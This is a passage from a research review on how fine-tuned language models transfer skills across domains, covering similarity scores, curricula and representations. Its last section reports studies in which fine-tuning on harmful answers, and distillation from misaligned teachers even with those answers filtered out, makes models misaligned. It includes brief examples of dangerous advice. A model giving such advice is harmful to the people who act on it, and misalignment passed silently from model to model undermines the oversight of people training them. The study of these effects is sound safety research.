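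The comparison covered only the problem statements, because the models are given nothing else during the test. However, fine-tuning trained them to write the worked solutions. Solutions by double counting may all contain a sentence such as "count the pairs in two ways", whatever the topic. Shared phrases or layout in the solutions could therefore account for some of the transfer.

The form of the answer could matter too. Pigeonhole problems often ask for the smallest number that guarantees some result, and the answer is often one more than a simple product. A model could learn this formula without learning the argument behind it. Rewriting the solutions so that those with the same method share no stock phrases or layout would help separate these possibilities.

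The data also make methods look more distinct than they usually are. gpt-oss solved each problem without being told which method to use, and the researchers kept the problem only if three judge models then agreed on its method. This favours textbook cases over problems that mix methods. One model wrote every group, so a difference in general style can't explain the result, but that model may have reused a template for each method. People checked 50 of the 2,000 problems.

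Selecting ordinary training data by skill has helped less. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.5 points over random selection for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 1.6 points when the training examples also spelled out the skills. It does not compare selection by skill with selection by topic.

A method is also only one kind of relational structure. The board puzzle and the gambler problem form an analogy in Gentner's sense, because the total corresponds to the average number of coins, the replacements correspond to the bets, and the moves preserve the quantity in both cases. But the experiment grouped problems by a method label without counting the relations each pair shared, so it didn't test whether an overlap score predicts transfer. The label describes what the solver does, which makes it more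 like a task than like the relations within a domain, such as those between a doctor and a patient. Askin and colleagues found a similar pattern for harmful behaviour, which spread more readily to new domains than to new tasks.

### One procedure in language, graphs and code

A stricter test keeps the structure identical and changes everything else. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. For example, making a salad requires preparing the vegetables (30 minutes) and the dressing (10 minutes), then combining and serving them (5 minutes). With enough helpers, the shortest possible time is 35 minutes.

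The researchers presented each problem in three ways:

- **Language:** a description of the steps, their durations and their order.
- **Graph:** a list of numbered points and the links between them, with a question about the longest path from start to end.
- **Code:** a Python function that finds the longest path, with a question about its output for a given input.

The same procedure solves all three versions, and every step and ordering constraint in one has a counterpart in the others, so their structural overlap is 1 by construction. If overlap were enough for transfer, a model trained on graphs should do well on the language problems.

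Training on one form of a problem generally did not improve performance on the others. The team trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,364 problems in one form (graphs, code or language) and tested them on 225 problems in all three. They tried three kinds of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. All four methods usually worked well on the trained form, although the smaller models still got only about half of the language problems right. Training on graphs or code did not reliably improve performance on language, even in larger models. Some combinations transferred significantly, such as a small Qwen model trained on graphs using its own correct solutions, but accuracy remained much lower than on the trained form.

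A graph-trained model was asked how long it would take to buy headphones when two of the steps could overlap. It added up all the durations and answered 44 minutes instead of 34. The model had learned to find the longest path in a graph but did not treat the description as a graph.

Transfer also depended on direction. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning showed some transfer from language to graphs but none from graphs to language. In a smaller experiment on school mathematics, the model trained on language solved 40.5% of the language problems and 48.5% of the code versions. The model trained on code solved 58.5% of the code versions but only 24% of the language problems. The results do not include the untrained model's scores on these tasks, so they don't show how much of this performance came from training.

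#### What the curriculum repaired

Lin and colleagues then trained the small Qwen model in two stages. The next table shows its accuracy on the language problems after reinforcement learning.

| Training | Accuracy on language problems |
|---|---|
| Language, 40 steps | 53.8% |
| Language, 80 steps | 69.8% |
| Graphs for 40 steps, then language for 40 | 78.2% |
| Code for 40 steps, then language for 40 | 38.2% |
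| Language for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 43.1% |
| Graphs and language mixed, 40 steps | 38.2% |

Training on graphs first and then on language worked better than training on language alone for the same number of steps, and it matched GPT-4o, which had no special training. The graph stage had taught the model something useful for language problems, even though the benefit didn't appear after graph training alone. The language stage seems to have helped the model apply the procedure to problems written in language. This resembles the effect of a hint in the radiation experiments, although the model needed 40 more steps of training.

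The code problems came from the same underlying problems, but code was a poor first stage of training. One reason is that the model had hardly learned to solve the code problems, reaching only 33.8% after 40 steps, and identical structure can't help if the model hasn't learned the procedure. After learning the procedure from graphs, the model reached 78.7% on code problems with 40 further steps on code, compared with 37.3% after 80 steps on code alone.

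The curriculum made little difference with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where accuracy was 24.9% with the graph stage and 24.4% with the same amount of language training. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained with reinforcement learning, the graph stage raised accuracy on the standard language problems only slightly, from 61.3% to 63.1%. It raised accuracy more, from 43.1% to 56.9%, on versions written in African American Vernacular English, which did not appear in training.

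Lin and colleagues also scored the structural similarity between individual problems, based on structure-mapping theory. The score gave a weight of 0.6 to the pattern of links between steps and 0.4 to the step durations. For a model trained on language and tested on graphs, success on a problem had a correlation of 0.148 with its similarity to a closely matching training problem, and 0.124 with the number of fairly similar training problems. Both are the highest values from a range of settings, and even the larger one accounts for only about 2% of the variation in success. For training on graphs and testing on language, neither measure predicted success.

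These results limit what we can conclude from the mathematics experiment. Goudarzi and colleagues used the same format in every group, an English problem with a worked solution, and found that a shared method mattered more than a shared topic. Lin and colleagues removed almost all surface similarity and found that a shared procedure was rarely enough for skills to transfer. Medical and financial advice are closer to the mathematics case, since both usually consist of questions and answers in ordinary language.

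### Changing only the story

*The Generalization Spectrum* tests a smaller change in surface features. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 64 competitive programming problems and tested it on variants of each one. Some variants required the same program in C++ instead of Python. Others kept the algorithm, inputs and outputs but changed the story. The team also tested the model on different problems from the same family of algorithms, and on problems chosen without regard to family.

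To compare training methods fairly, the table uses versions of the model that had learned the original problems about equally well. It also includes an untrained model with the solution to the matching original problem in its prompt.

| Test | Untrained | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning | Solution in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 26% | 61% | 60% | 65% |
| Same problem, in C++ | 24% | 41% | 54% | 57% |
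| Same problem, new story | 29% | 31% | 38% | 63% |
| New problem, same family | 24% | 19% | 33% | 17% |
| New problem, any family | 22% | 22% | 35% | 10% |

After training by imitation, the model chose the wrong algorithm less often on the original problems, but nearly all of this improvement disappeared when the story changed. It had learned to recognize the original wording more than the structure of the problem. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about a third of its gain under the new story.

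The untrained model did not have this difficulty when its prompt included a solution. A more detailed solution and a hint about how the two problems corresponded raised its success on new stories from 64% to 80%. As in the human experiments, applying a known analogy was much easier than recognizing one unprompted.

Neither training method helped more with problems from the same family than with other problems. This is only weak evidence against the mathematics result, because the model trained on all 64 problems together. Those problems covered 27 families, and the supposedly unrelated test problems came from 23 of them, so most of the test problems probably shared an algorithm with some training problem.

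### From sports to healthcare

Results are more favourable when the domain changes but structure and format stay the same. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) taught models to estimate hidden qualities from limited evidence. A sports scenario might report which teams won three matches and ask how skilled one player is, how hard that player tried in one match, and who would win the next. A healthcare scenario replaces teams with groups of patients, a win with a better response to a metabolic test, and skill with a patient's insulin sensitivity. For each question, a short program calculated the probability of every answer from 0 to 100, and fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce those probabilities.

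A model trained only on sports made smaller errors on healthcare than the original model did. Training on sports, healthcare and a third, general domain reduced the errors further. Sports and healthcare have little subject matter in common, so shared topic is unlikely to explain why training on one helped with the other.

Shared format is a stronger alternative explanation for the transfer. Most scenarios in both domains had the same layout, question types and answer scale. The original model also tended to answer with certain numbers, such as multiples of ten, and correcting that would reduce errors in any domain. Training on these scenarios even improved the match between confidence and accuracy on general multiple-choice exams, which have no teams or hidden skills. On one such exam, the average gap fell from 0.281 to 0.112 for a Llama model. Some of the improvement was therefore a general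 change in how the model expresses uncertainty. A useful control would be to train a model on sports questions with the same layout and scale but different relations between skill, effort and results.

### Research abstracts in nine languages

*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2026) tested whether a measure of structure predicts transfer between languages. The models labelled each sentence of an abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. For each of the 72 ordered pairs of nine languages, the researchers trained on one language and tested on the other.

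Structural similarity here is one minus the average of six distances between the training corpora, including differences in how often each label occurs, how long sections are, and where one section ends and the next begins. Chinese and Russian are unrelated languages but scored 0.89 because abstracts in both nearly always begin with the objective and omit the background.

Structural similarity correlated with transfer in all four models, at 0.31 to 0.37, which accounts for about 9% to 14% of the variation. Similarity between the languages themselves, in features such as grammar and ancestry, was not a consistent predictor. However, how well a model performed in its training language predicted transfer better than either, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.86. Partial correlations adjust for this:

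| Model | Structural similarity | Adjusted for performance in the training language | Label frequencies alone, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.372* | 0.153 | 0.347* |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.343* | 0.274* | 0.251* |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.308* | 0.080 | 0.146 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.312* | 0.269* | 0.406* |

Asterisks mark correlations that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, assuming the 72 pairs are independent. Each language appears in 16 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the asterisks suggest.

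After adjustment, the combined score remained significant in two models and label frequency in three. Label frequency, such as how often abstracts contain a background sentence, is hardly a relation between sentences. The Chinese training data contains almost no background sentences, so a model trained on it may fail to use that label in Spanish for that reason alone. The position of section boundaries, which is closer to relational structure, had no significant effect in any model after adjustment. The three larger models were also given one sentence at a time, so they could not use the order of sentences in an abstract. The study is better evidence for matching label frequencies than for analogy.

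### Reinforcement learning across domains

Several other teams have used reinforcement learning to train models on one domain and measured how performance changed in others. Their results often look like transfer by shared structure, but few of the experiments rule out other explanations.

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which compared six negotiation tasks, the largest transfer gains were between the two that involved bargaining over a price. Training on the first raised the score on the second from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score on the first from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on either of two tasks about dividing up items also improved the other, but by less. Price negotiations share a topic and vocabulary as well as the roles of buyer and seller, so either shared topic or shared method could explain these results.

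Puzzles and mathematics overlap less in topic. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on logic puzzles, with no mathematics. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Both kinds of problem require searching, checking and backtracking. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, although the model made little progress on the games themselves. The paper suggests that algebra improved because both involve satisfying constraints. Neither result is compared with the effect of equally demanding training that lacks the shared operations, so the gains could also come from better general habits, such as checking an answer.

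One-way transfer is harder to explain by shared structure. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that mathematics and code helped each other, and that training on code improved mathematics more (15.4%) than code itself (9.5%). Neither helped with reasoning that relies heavily on factual knowledge, but training on such reasoning helped with mathematics and code. The overlap score is also asymmetric, but nobody has shown that this explains the results.

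Transfer can also depend more on the test domain itself than on its relation to the training domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other domains, but improved little at logic, simulation and questions about tables unless they trained on those domains directly. According to the study, the domains with small gains are less common in pretraining data. This may mean that reinforcement learning mainly draws out skills a model already has. In that case, training on one domain would transfer little to a second that the model had barely encountered, even if the two had high structural overlap.

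## Can similarity scores computed before training predict transfer?

The surest way to measure transfer is to train on one domain and test on another. Researchers have long wanted a score that takes less compute and is available before training, mainly to choose a dataset or a pretrained network to start from. Older scores compare inputs, labels or weights. More recently, researchers working on language models have studied how a particular model stores the information that a new task needs.

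### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one domain (the source) will work in another (the target). Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. For yes-or-no classification, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(U_S,U_T)+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

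- **Errors.** ε_T(h) is the share of target examples that the classifier h gets wrong, and ε_S(h) is its error in the source.
- **Divergence.** The second term measures how different the inputs of the two domains look to classifiers of the chosen kind. Take any two such classifiers and compare how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap.
- **Sampling.** The square root allows for estimating the divergence from m′ unlabelled examples per domain. It grows with d, which measures how flexible the classifiers are, and shrinks as m′ increases.
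- **Best joint error.** λ is the combined error, over both domains, of the single classifier that does best on the two together.

Training a classifier to tell the two domains apart gives an estimate of a divergence of this kind. The estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of the classifier's two error rates). It is 1.6 if the classifier mistakes 10% of each domain for the other, and 0 if the classifier does no better than chance.

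Shared relations can affect the bound through λ, which is small if one rule gives the right answers in both domains, whatever the objects. However, computing λ requires labelled examples from the target. The divergence can be computed from inputs alone, but vocabulary separates medical questions from financial ones almost perfectly, so the divergence between them is close to 2. Half of that is close to 1, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most about 100%. It is therefore uninformative about domains that share relations but look different, which matter most here.

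The bound is also only an upper limit on error in the target. To apply it to spillover, we could count a harmless answer in the target as an "error" by a model trained to be harmful. A low bound would then guarantee that the harm spreads to the target, but a high bound would not rule that out.

### Scores from weights, labels and features

*Task2Vec*, *Task2Vec* (2019), describes a task by which weights matter to it. The method takes one pretrained image network, retrains its final classifier on the task, and measures how sensitive the predictions are to the other weights. For weight i, this is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix:

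$$F_{ii}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Averaging the Fisher values over groups of weights gives a vector for each task, and tasks with nearby vectors count as similar. *Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning* (2022) explains that every task must use the same starting network, because Fisher values from different networks are not comparable.

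Squaring the gradients discards their signs. Gradients of (2, −1) and (−2, 1) both become (4, 1), so two tasks that change the weights in opposite directions can look identical. This might make good and bad medical advice look very similar.

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, start from a classifier already trained on the source. They run the target data through it once and calculate how well its guesses about source labels predict the target labels:

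$$\text{LEEP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_z \hat p(y_i\mid z)\,M(x_i)_z$$

where M(xᵢ)_z is the probability the classifier gives to source label z for target example i, and p̂(y | z) is how often target label y goes with source label z. Suppose the source labels are "complaint" and "praise", and the target task is to identify customers who want a refund. If the classifier confidently calls every refund request a complaint and everything else praise, the score is 0, the maximum. If it gives both labels a probability of 0.5 for every message, and half the messages are refund requests, the score is log 0.5, or about −0.69.

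In transfer between two image datasets, LEEP's correlation with actual accuracy was up to 30% better than the best competing measure's. *PACTran* (2022) objects that LEEP estimates p̂ and scores it on the same examples, so it behaves more like training error than error on new data.

*LogME* (2021) dispenses with source labels and asks how well a pretrained network's features explain the target labels:

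$$\text{LogME}=\frac1n\max_{\alpha,\beta}\,\log\int p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,p(w\mid\alpha)\,dw$$

Here F holds the features of the n target examples, and w holds the weights of a linear model that predicts the labels y from them. The constant α controls how large the weights tend to be, and β controls how closely the model should fit the labels. The integral averages over all possible weights, so a fit that works only for a few finely tuned values of w adds little to the score. *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for RF Domain Adaptation* (2022) notes that LogME tracked transfer accuracy better than LEEP in image classification.

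### Transfer among 33 language tasks

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, carried this approach over to language. They used BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, and 33 tasks of three kinds: classifying or scoring texts, answering questions, and labelling each word in a sentence. For each ordered pair, they fine-tuned BERT on the source and then on the target, and compared the result with fine-tuning on the target alone:

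$$g_{s\to t}=\frac{p_{s\to t}-p_t}{p_t}$$

An improvement from 50% to 60% is therefore a gain of 20%. The next table covers the setting where the source had all its training data and the target had only 1,000 examples. Each figure is the gain from the best source of that kind, averaged over the targets.

| Source | Target: classification | Target: question answering | Target: word labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
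| Classification | 56.9% | 36.8% | 2.0% |
| Question answering | 44.3% | 63.3% | 5.3% |
| Word labelling | 45.6% | 39.2% | 20.9% |

Sources of the same kind as the target helped most, but the others often helped too. Similarity between particular tasks also mattered. For two tasks about whether sentences mean the same thing, the best source was a third such task with only 7,000 examples. It helped more than datasets with several hundred thousand. Shared subject matter seemed to help among the question-answering tasks, several of which drew on Wikipedia.

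Other results fit neither explanation. Training first on labeling parts of speech produced large gains on DROP, a question-answering dataset. When source and target both had only 1,000 examples, training first on scoring sentence similarity gave the best results on six of the 11 classification tasks. Four of those six were about whether one sentence follows from another. Vu and colleagues concluded that no single factor, such as data size, task similarity or domain similarity, predicted the gains in every setting.

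They then tried two scores. TextEmb averages BERT's activations over the inputs in a dataset and ignores the labels. TaskEmb adapts Task2Vec by fine-tuning BERT on each task and computing the Fisher diagonal. Sources whose vectors had a high cosine similarity to the target's were generally better choices than the largest datasets. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found the same advantage over dataset size, both for Fisher vectors and for an approximation that needs less compute.

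Relations could affect all of these scores, but only indirectly:

| Score | What it uses | Needs target labels? | How a shared relation could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Inputs from both domains | No | Makes the inputs harder to tell apart |
| λ | The best single rule for both domains | Yes | Lets one rule fit both |
| Task2Vec and TaskEmb | Sensitivity to each weight | Yes | Both tasks depend on the weights that process it |
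| LEEP | A source classifier's predictions | Yes | Source and target labels both depend on it |
| LogME | Pretrained features | Yes | The features encode it |
| TextEmb | Average activations | No | The activations encode it |

Topic, wording and format can affect every row in the same way. Unlike structural overlap, none of the scores matches the elements of one domain to those of the other.

TaskEmb scores are also not strictly computed before training, since they require a copy of BERT fine-tuned on each task. The method still saves work because it needs 33 training runs instead of one for each of the 1,056 ordered pairs. Its cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict which of two tasks helps the other more.

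The transfer that Vu and colleagues measured also differs from spillover because their models went on to train on the target, whereas spillover appears without that training. Fine-tuning on one task could prepare a model to learn a second task quickly without changing how the model handles the second task before training on it.

### Facts a model can build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, examined facts that a model already knows, such as that Paris is in Europe. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on sentences that linked some places to their continent's animal. The sentences presented the animals as emblems in a novel and never mentioned that they were assigned by continent. They then tested whether a model that had learned to link Paris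 with the crab would also choose the crab for Munich.

The researchers did this with 70 relations in 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so the differences lay in how well it handled new places, people or companies.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers computed a score they call pre-linearity, which is the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of the entries in an activation. They compressed the model's activation at the word "Munich" to 16 numbers and used the probe to predict "Europe" from them. They scored the probe only on subjects left out of its training. As a rival predictor, they measured recall, or how accurately the model could state the original facts.

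| Predictor | Correlation with generalization across relations |
|---|---|
| Pre-linearity | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Pre-linearity, adjusted for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Pre-linearity, adjusted for recall, number of answers, number of subjects and how common the subjects are | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, adjusted for pre-linearity | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The ranges are over the 11 models. A model can evidently know a fact without being able to build on it.

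The probe also partly predicted which mistakes the models would make. Its three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the fine-tuned models' errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. The original model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

Part of this success follows from the design, because the probe and the fine-tuned model face nearly the same problem of learning from some subjects how to classify others. Renaming "Europe" as "crab" makes no difference to a probe, so measuring pre-linearity is in effect a low-compute trial run of the fine-tuning. This makes it useful for forecasting, but the correlation alone does not establish that linear storage causes generalization.

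Like the experiments with chairs and sofas, this one concerned something closer to a shared attribute than to a matching system of relations. It still shows a limit of any score based on structure alone. Fine-tuning may generalize along only one of two relations, even when both group their subjects equally neatly and the model recalls both equally well. Listing the relations in each domain would not show which of the two fine-tuning will follow.

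### The same data with a different random seed

Chance can affect how a network stores information. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The data described an artificial world of 5,175 cities through statements such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so each network had to infer the map from these statements.

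Fine-tuning then taught the networks a new task. Given four cities, they had to find the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Each test problem mixed cities from both groups.

After pretraining, the networks' losses were within 5% of one another. After fine-tuning, the median network solved 89% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, but accuracy on mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 networks reached 30%, and 216 did not exceed 20.5%, a threshold Yang and Park set just above what a network could achieve without a joint map. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variation.

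Yang and Park then changed the representations directly:

- **Supplying the map.** Networks that received each city's true coordinates throughout training reached 90% on mixed problems, compared with 17% without them. Shuffled coordinates left accuracy at 17%.
- **Copying a better map.** Two poor networks reached 28% and 27% after training that pulled their internal activations towards those of a successful network. Training them to imitate the successful network's outputs left both at 7%.
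- **Language models.** Pythia is a family of public models that includes ten versions differing only in seed. The team taught them which invented people lived in which cities and which countries the cities were in, then asked for the people's countries. The weakest 160-million-parameter version answered 22% of the test questions. It reached 40% with activations copied from a stronger version, and 26% in a control that held its activations near their own earlier values. Copying also worked at 410 million parameters, but only from deep layers.

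In another set of networks, no pretraining statement linked a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold on mixed problems, and neither did any of 25 runs in which the networks first had extra training on statements that linked the two groups. The networks had learned the two halves of a single map separately, and later training did not join them. Doshi and colleagues' artificial languages likewise became aligned only through mixed training data.

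#### What a score of the domains must miss

All 278 networks faced the same groups of cities and the same task. A score computed from the domains alone would have made the same forecast for every network, so it could have explained none of the differences between them. In general, if we measure the transfer T for many pairs of domains in many models, its variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\operatorname{Var}_{A,B}\bigl(\mathbb E_m[T]\bigr)+\mathbb E_{A,B}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_m(T)\bigr]$$

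where m stands for the model. The first part is how much average transfer differs between pairs of domains. The second is how much models differ on the same pair. Structural overlap, like any score that ignores the model, can explain at most the first part.

Suppose that half the pairs have an average transfer of 0.1 and half an average of 0.5, and that results for each pair vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance between pairs and the variance between models are then both 0.04, so even a perfect similarity score for the domains would explain only half the total variance. This limit matters less to someone who has one model and wants to rank the domains most at risk, because a seed that increases transfer everywhere leaves the ranking the same, although the ranking does change if seeds affect which domains a model aligns.

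Measures taken from inside the model can also predict generalization poorly. Yang and Park tried several summaries of activation geometry, and none correlated with generalization more strongly than 0.16. Pretraining loss did better, at −0.41, but it was poor at identifying the best networks. A linear readout of the answer to the new task, taken before fine-tuning, had a correlation of 0.32, which rose to 0.64 when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the activations. Of the 27 networks with the highest readout scores, seven were among the best 15. As with pre-linearity, it was more useful to test whether the network already held the answer in an accessible form.

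### Related tasks and similar representations

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether related tasks lead networks to similar representations. Some of the tasks concern permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to n. A descent is a place where the next number is smaller, so [3, 1, 4, 2] has two. The number of recoils is the number of descents in the inverse permutation, which lists the position of 1, then the position of 2, and so on. The inverse of [3, 1, 4, 2] is [2, 4, 1, 3], which has one descent, so [3, 1, 4, 2] has one recoil.

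The team trained 48 small transformers, three for each of 16 properties, which formed eight related pairs such as descents and recoils. The average CKA (the measure of shared arrangement) was 0.138 between networks trained on related properties and 0.090 between the others. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.015). For all eight pairs, CKA was higher when the team transformed one network's input to match the relation, for example by inverting the permutation for recoils. The networks' representations therefore reflected the specific relation between the properties, although their overall similarity was low.

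The pattern was less clear when each network learned four properties. The average CKA between two networks was 0.294 when their sets of properties contained no related pairs, 0.275 with one, 0.266 with two and 0.365 with four. Going from no related pairs to four changed CKA by 0.07 ± 0.21 and increased it in only seven of 12 comparisons. These figures compare the representations of separately trained networks and do not measure transfer, so they are not evidence that related tasks fail to help each other.

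Meng and colleagues trained transformers on a mixture of eight integer arithmetic tasks, then fine-tuned them on 20 examples of subtracting 1. Accuracy was 72% when the mixture included adding 1 and 17% when it didn't, but leaving that task out also changed the amount of training on the other tasks. A mixture of 16 tasks that included adding 1 led to only 21%, or 36% with twice as much pretraining, so including a related task did not guarantee high accuracy. Adding 1 and subtracting 1 are also written in similar ways, so the result does not separate the effect of a shared relation from that of a shared format.

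### Shared components and weight changes

Two tasks may also rely on the same parts of a model. Li and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components contributed to a fine-tuned model's output and kept the 400 most important connections for each task. They then compared these across tasks. In GPT-2 Small, training on the sentiment of Yelp reviews had opposite effects on two tasks with similar overlap:

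| Second task | Overlap with Yelp sentiment | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 45% | +47% |
| Translation of software texts | 41% | −55% |

The kernel formula allows for this, because the training errors set the direction of the effect.

Among dissimilar tasks, greater overlap tended to go with greater losses. To find out whether the shared components were responsible, Li and colleagues froze them and fine-tuned the rest of the model. In all nine combinations they tried, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, with relative gains of 2% to 84%. However, they did not report a comparison with freezing the same number of randomly chosen components, so part of the benefit may have come from training fewer weights, which limits how much a model can change.

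*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) compared whole models instead of components. It used tuning vectors, which are a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Among versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the medicine vector was at right angles to the mathematics and code vectors, which were somewhat similar to each other.

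A cosine near 0 is weak evidence that two domains share nothing. Two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, and quite different changes to the weights can have similar effects on behaviour. The medical model also came from a different team than the other two, so the vectors may partly reflect how each team trained. In any case, computing either tuning vectors or Li and colleagues' components requires first fine-tuning a model on both domains.

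### Transfer as its own measure of similarity

Another proposal defines the similarity of two tasks by the transfer between them. To compare addition with subtraction, one could fine-tune a model on 200 addition problems and then on 10 subtraction problems, and measure how much better it subtracts than a model trained only on the 10 subtraction problems. Repeating this for every ordered pair of tasks gives a table of similarities. This method doesn't require a chosen list of relations, and its scores can differ by direction, as transfer does.

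The result depends on the model as well as the tasks. A model that already solves 95% of subtraction problems can gain at most 5 percentage points, so addition will seem less similar to subtraction than it does in a weaker model. A large model may also learn so much from the 10 examples that the addition problems barely help.

Similarity defined as measured transfer cannot forecast transfer, because computing it requires the training whose effects we want to predict. It would also make the claim that similar tasks transfer to each other true by definition. Measured transfer is more useful as the outcome against which to test other scores. It could serve as a forecast if results from a small model also held for a large one. They may not, since Yang and Park's networks differed sevenfold in how well they generalized despite having the same size, architecture and dataset.

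## Does unwanted behaviour spread along shared structure?

Goudarzi and colleagues varied topic and method independently to find out whether a mathematical skill transfers to new problems through a shared topic or a shared method. Askin and colleagues used a similar design for harmful behaviour, independently varying a prompt's domain and task. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of the idea that fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice leads it to give bad financial advice because the two domains share relations.

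### Twelve kinds of harmful answer

The domains were medicine, finance and sport, and the tasks were advice, tutoring, critique and summarization. Each of the 12 combinations, or cells, had 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and every prompt came with a good answer and a harmful one. The tasks differed in what made an answer harmful:

- **Advice.** The user describes a situation and asks what to do. The harmful answer endorses something dangerous, such as stopping an antidepressant without seeing a doctor.
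- **Tutoring.** The user asks how something works, and the harmful answer distorts it. One told a motocross rider that hesitation causes most crashes, so it is best to ride at whatever speed feels confident.
- **Critique.** The user shows the model a text and asks whether it is any good. The harmful answer praises reckless content, such as a post telling new investors to put all their money into clean energy.
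- **Summarization.** The user pastes in a short passage, and the harmful summary leaves out its warnings.

The researchers fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the harmful answers from one cell at a time and tested each resulting model on all 12 cells. They also tested the models on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, with 60 prompts for each task.

Misalignment was usually highest when the test task matched the training task, and it varied much less with the test domain. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring gave many more misaligned answers to tutoring prompts in every domain than a model trained on harmful critiques did. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, in both directions. All three models showed this pattern.

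The training task also affected how much misalignment a model showed overall. For the OLMo model, the average rate over the 12 cells was 62.7% after training on tutoring, 52.3% after advice, 46.7% after critique and 24.2% after summarization. For the same models, averages by training domain ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%. These averages show only that some training sets are more harmful than others. If shared structure guides the spread, misalignment should also depend on how closely the training cell matches the test cell.

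#### Room for harm

Summaries might have low rates of misaligned answers because they offer less opportunity for harm. To check this, Askin and colleagues had a language model label each of the 240 broader prompts low, medium or high according to how easily an answer could be both coherent and harmful. "I've had enough of my husband" was labelled high, and a request to check a grandmother's rules for cooking steak was labelled low. Prompts with higher labels generally drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

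In this set, each task had equal numbers of prompts labelled low, medium and high for room for harm, so differences in room for harm, at least as the labels measured it, can't explain why misalignment followed the task there. The 12 cells were not balanced this way.

The researchers also accepted training summaries with alignment scores up to 40 instead of the usual 30, partly because too few met the stricter limit. As a result, some of the summaries the models learned from would not have counted as misaligned.

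### Copying a misaligned model

The same study used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teachers had been fine-tuned on one harmful cell, and the students started out harmless. Both were given the 240 broader prompts, and the researchers removed misaligned answers from the teachers' text. The students still became misaligned, an effect called subliminal learning.

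How often the students gave misaligned answers depended on the training method. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teachers gave misaligned answers 49.8% of the time on average. The rate was 27.1% for students that imitated the teachers' filtered text, and 39.7% for students that also matched the teachers' probabilities for every possible next word. In a third method, the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored the words the student had chosen, and the rate was still 38.9%.

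The next table gives rates for some of the students that matched their teacher's probabilities. Misalignment in these students also followed the teacher's task more than its domain.

| Teacher's training | Medical tutoring | Finance tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 45.2% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| Finance tutoring | 53.0% | 61.3% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
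| Medical advice | 44.2% | 28.0% | 87.5% | 4.5% |
| Sports summarization | 8.5% | 10.5% | 22.2% | 24.5% |

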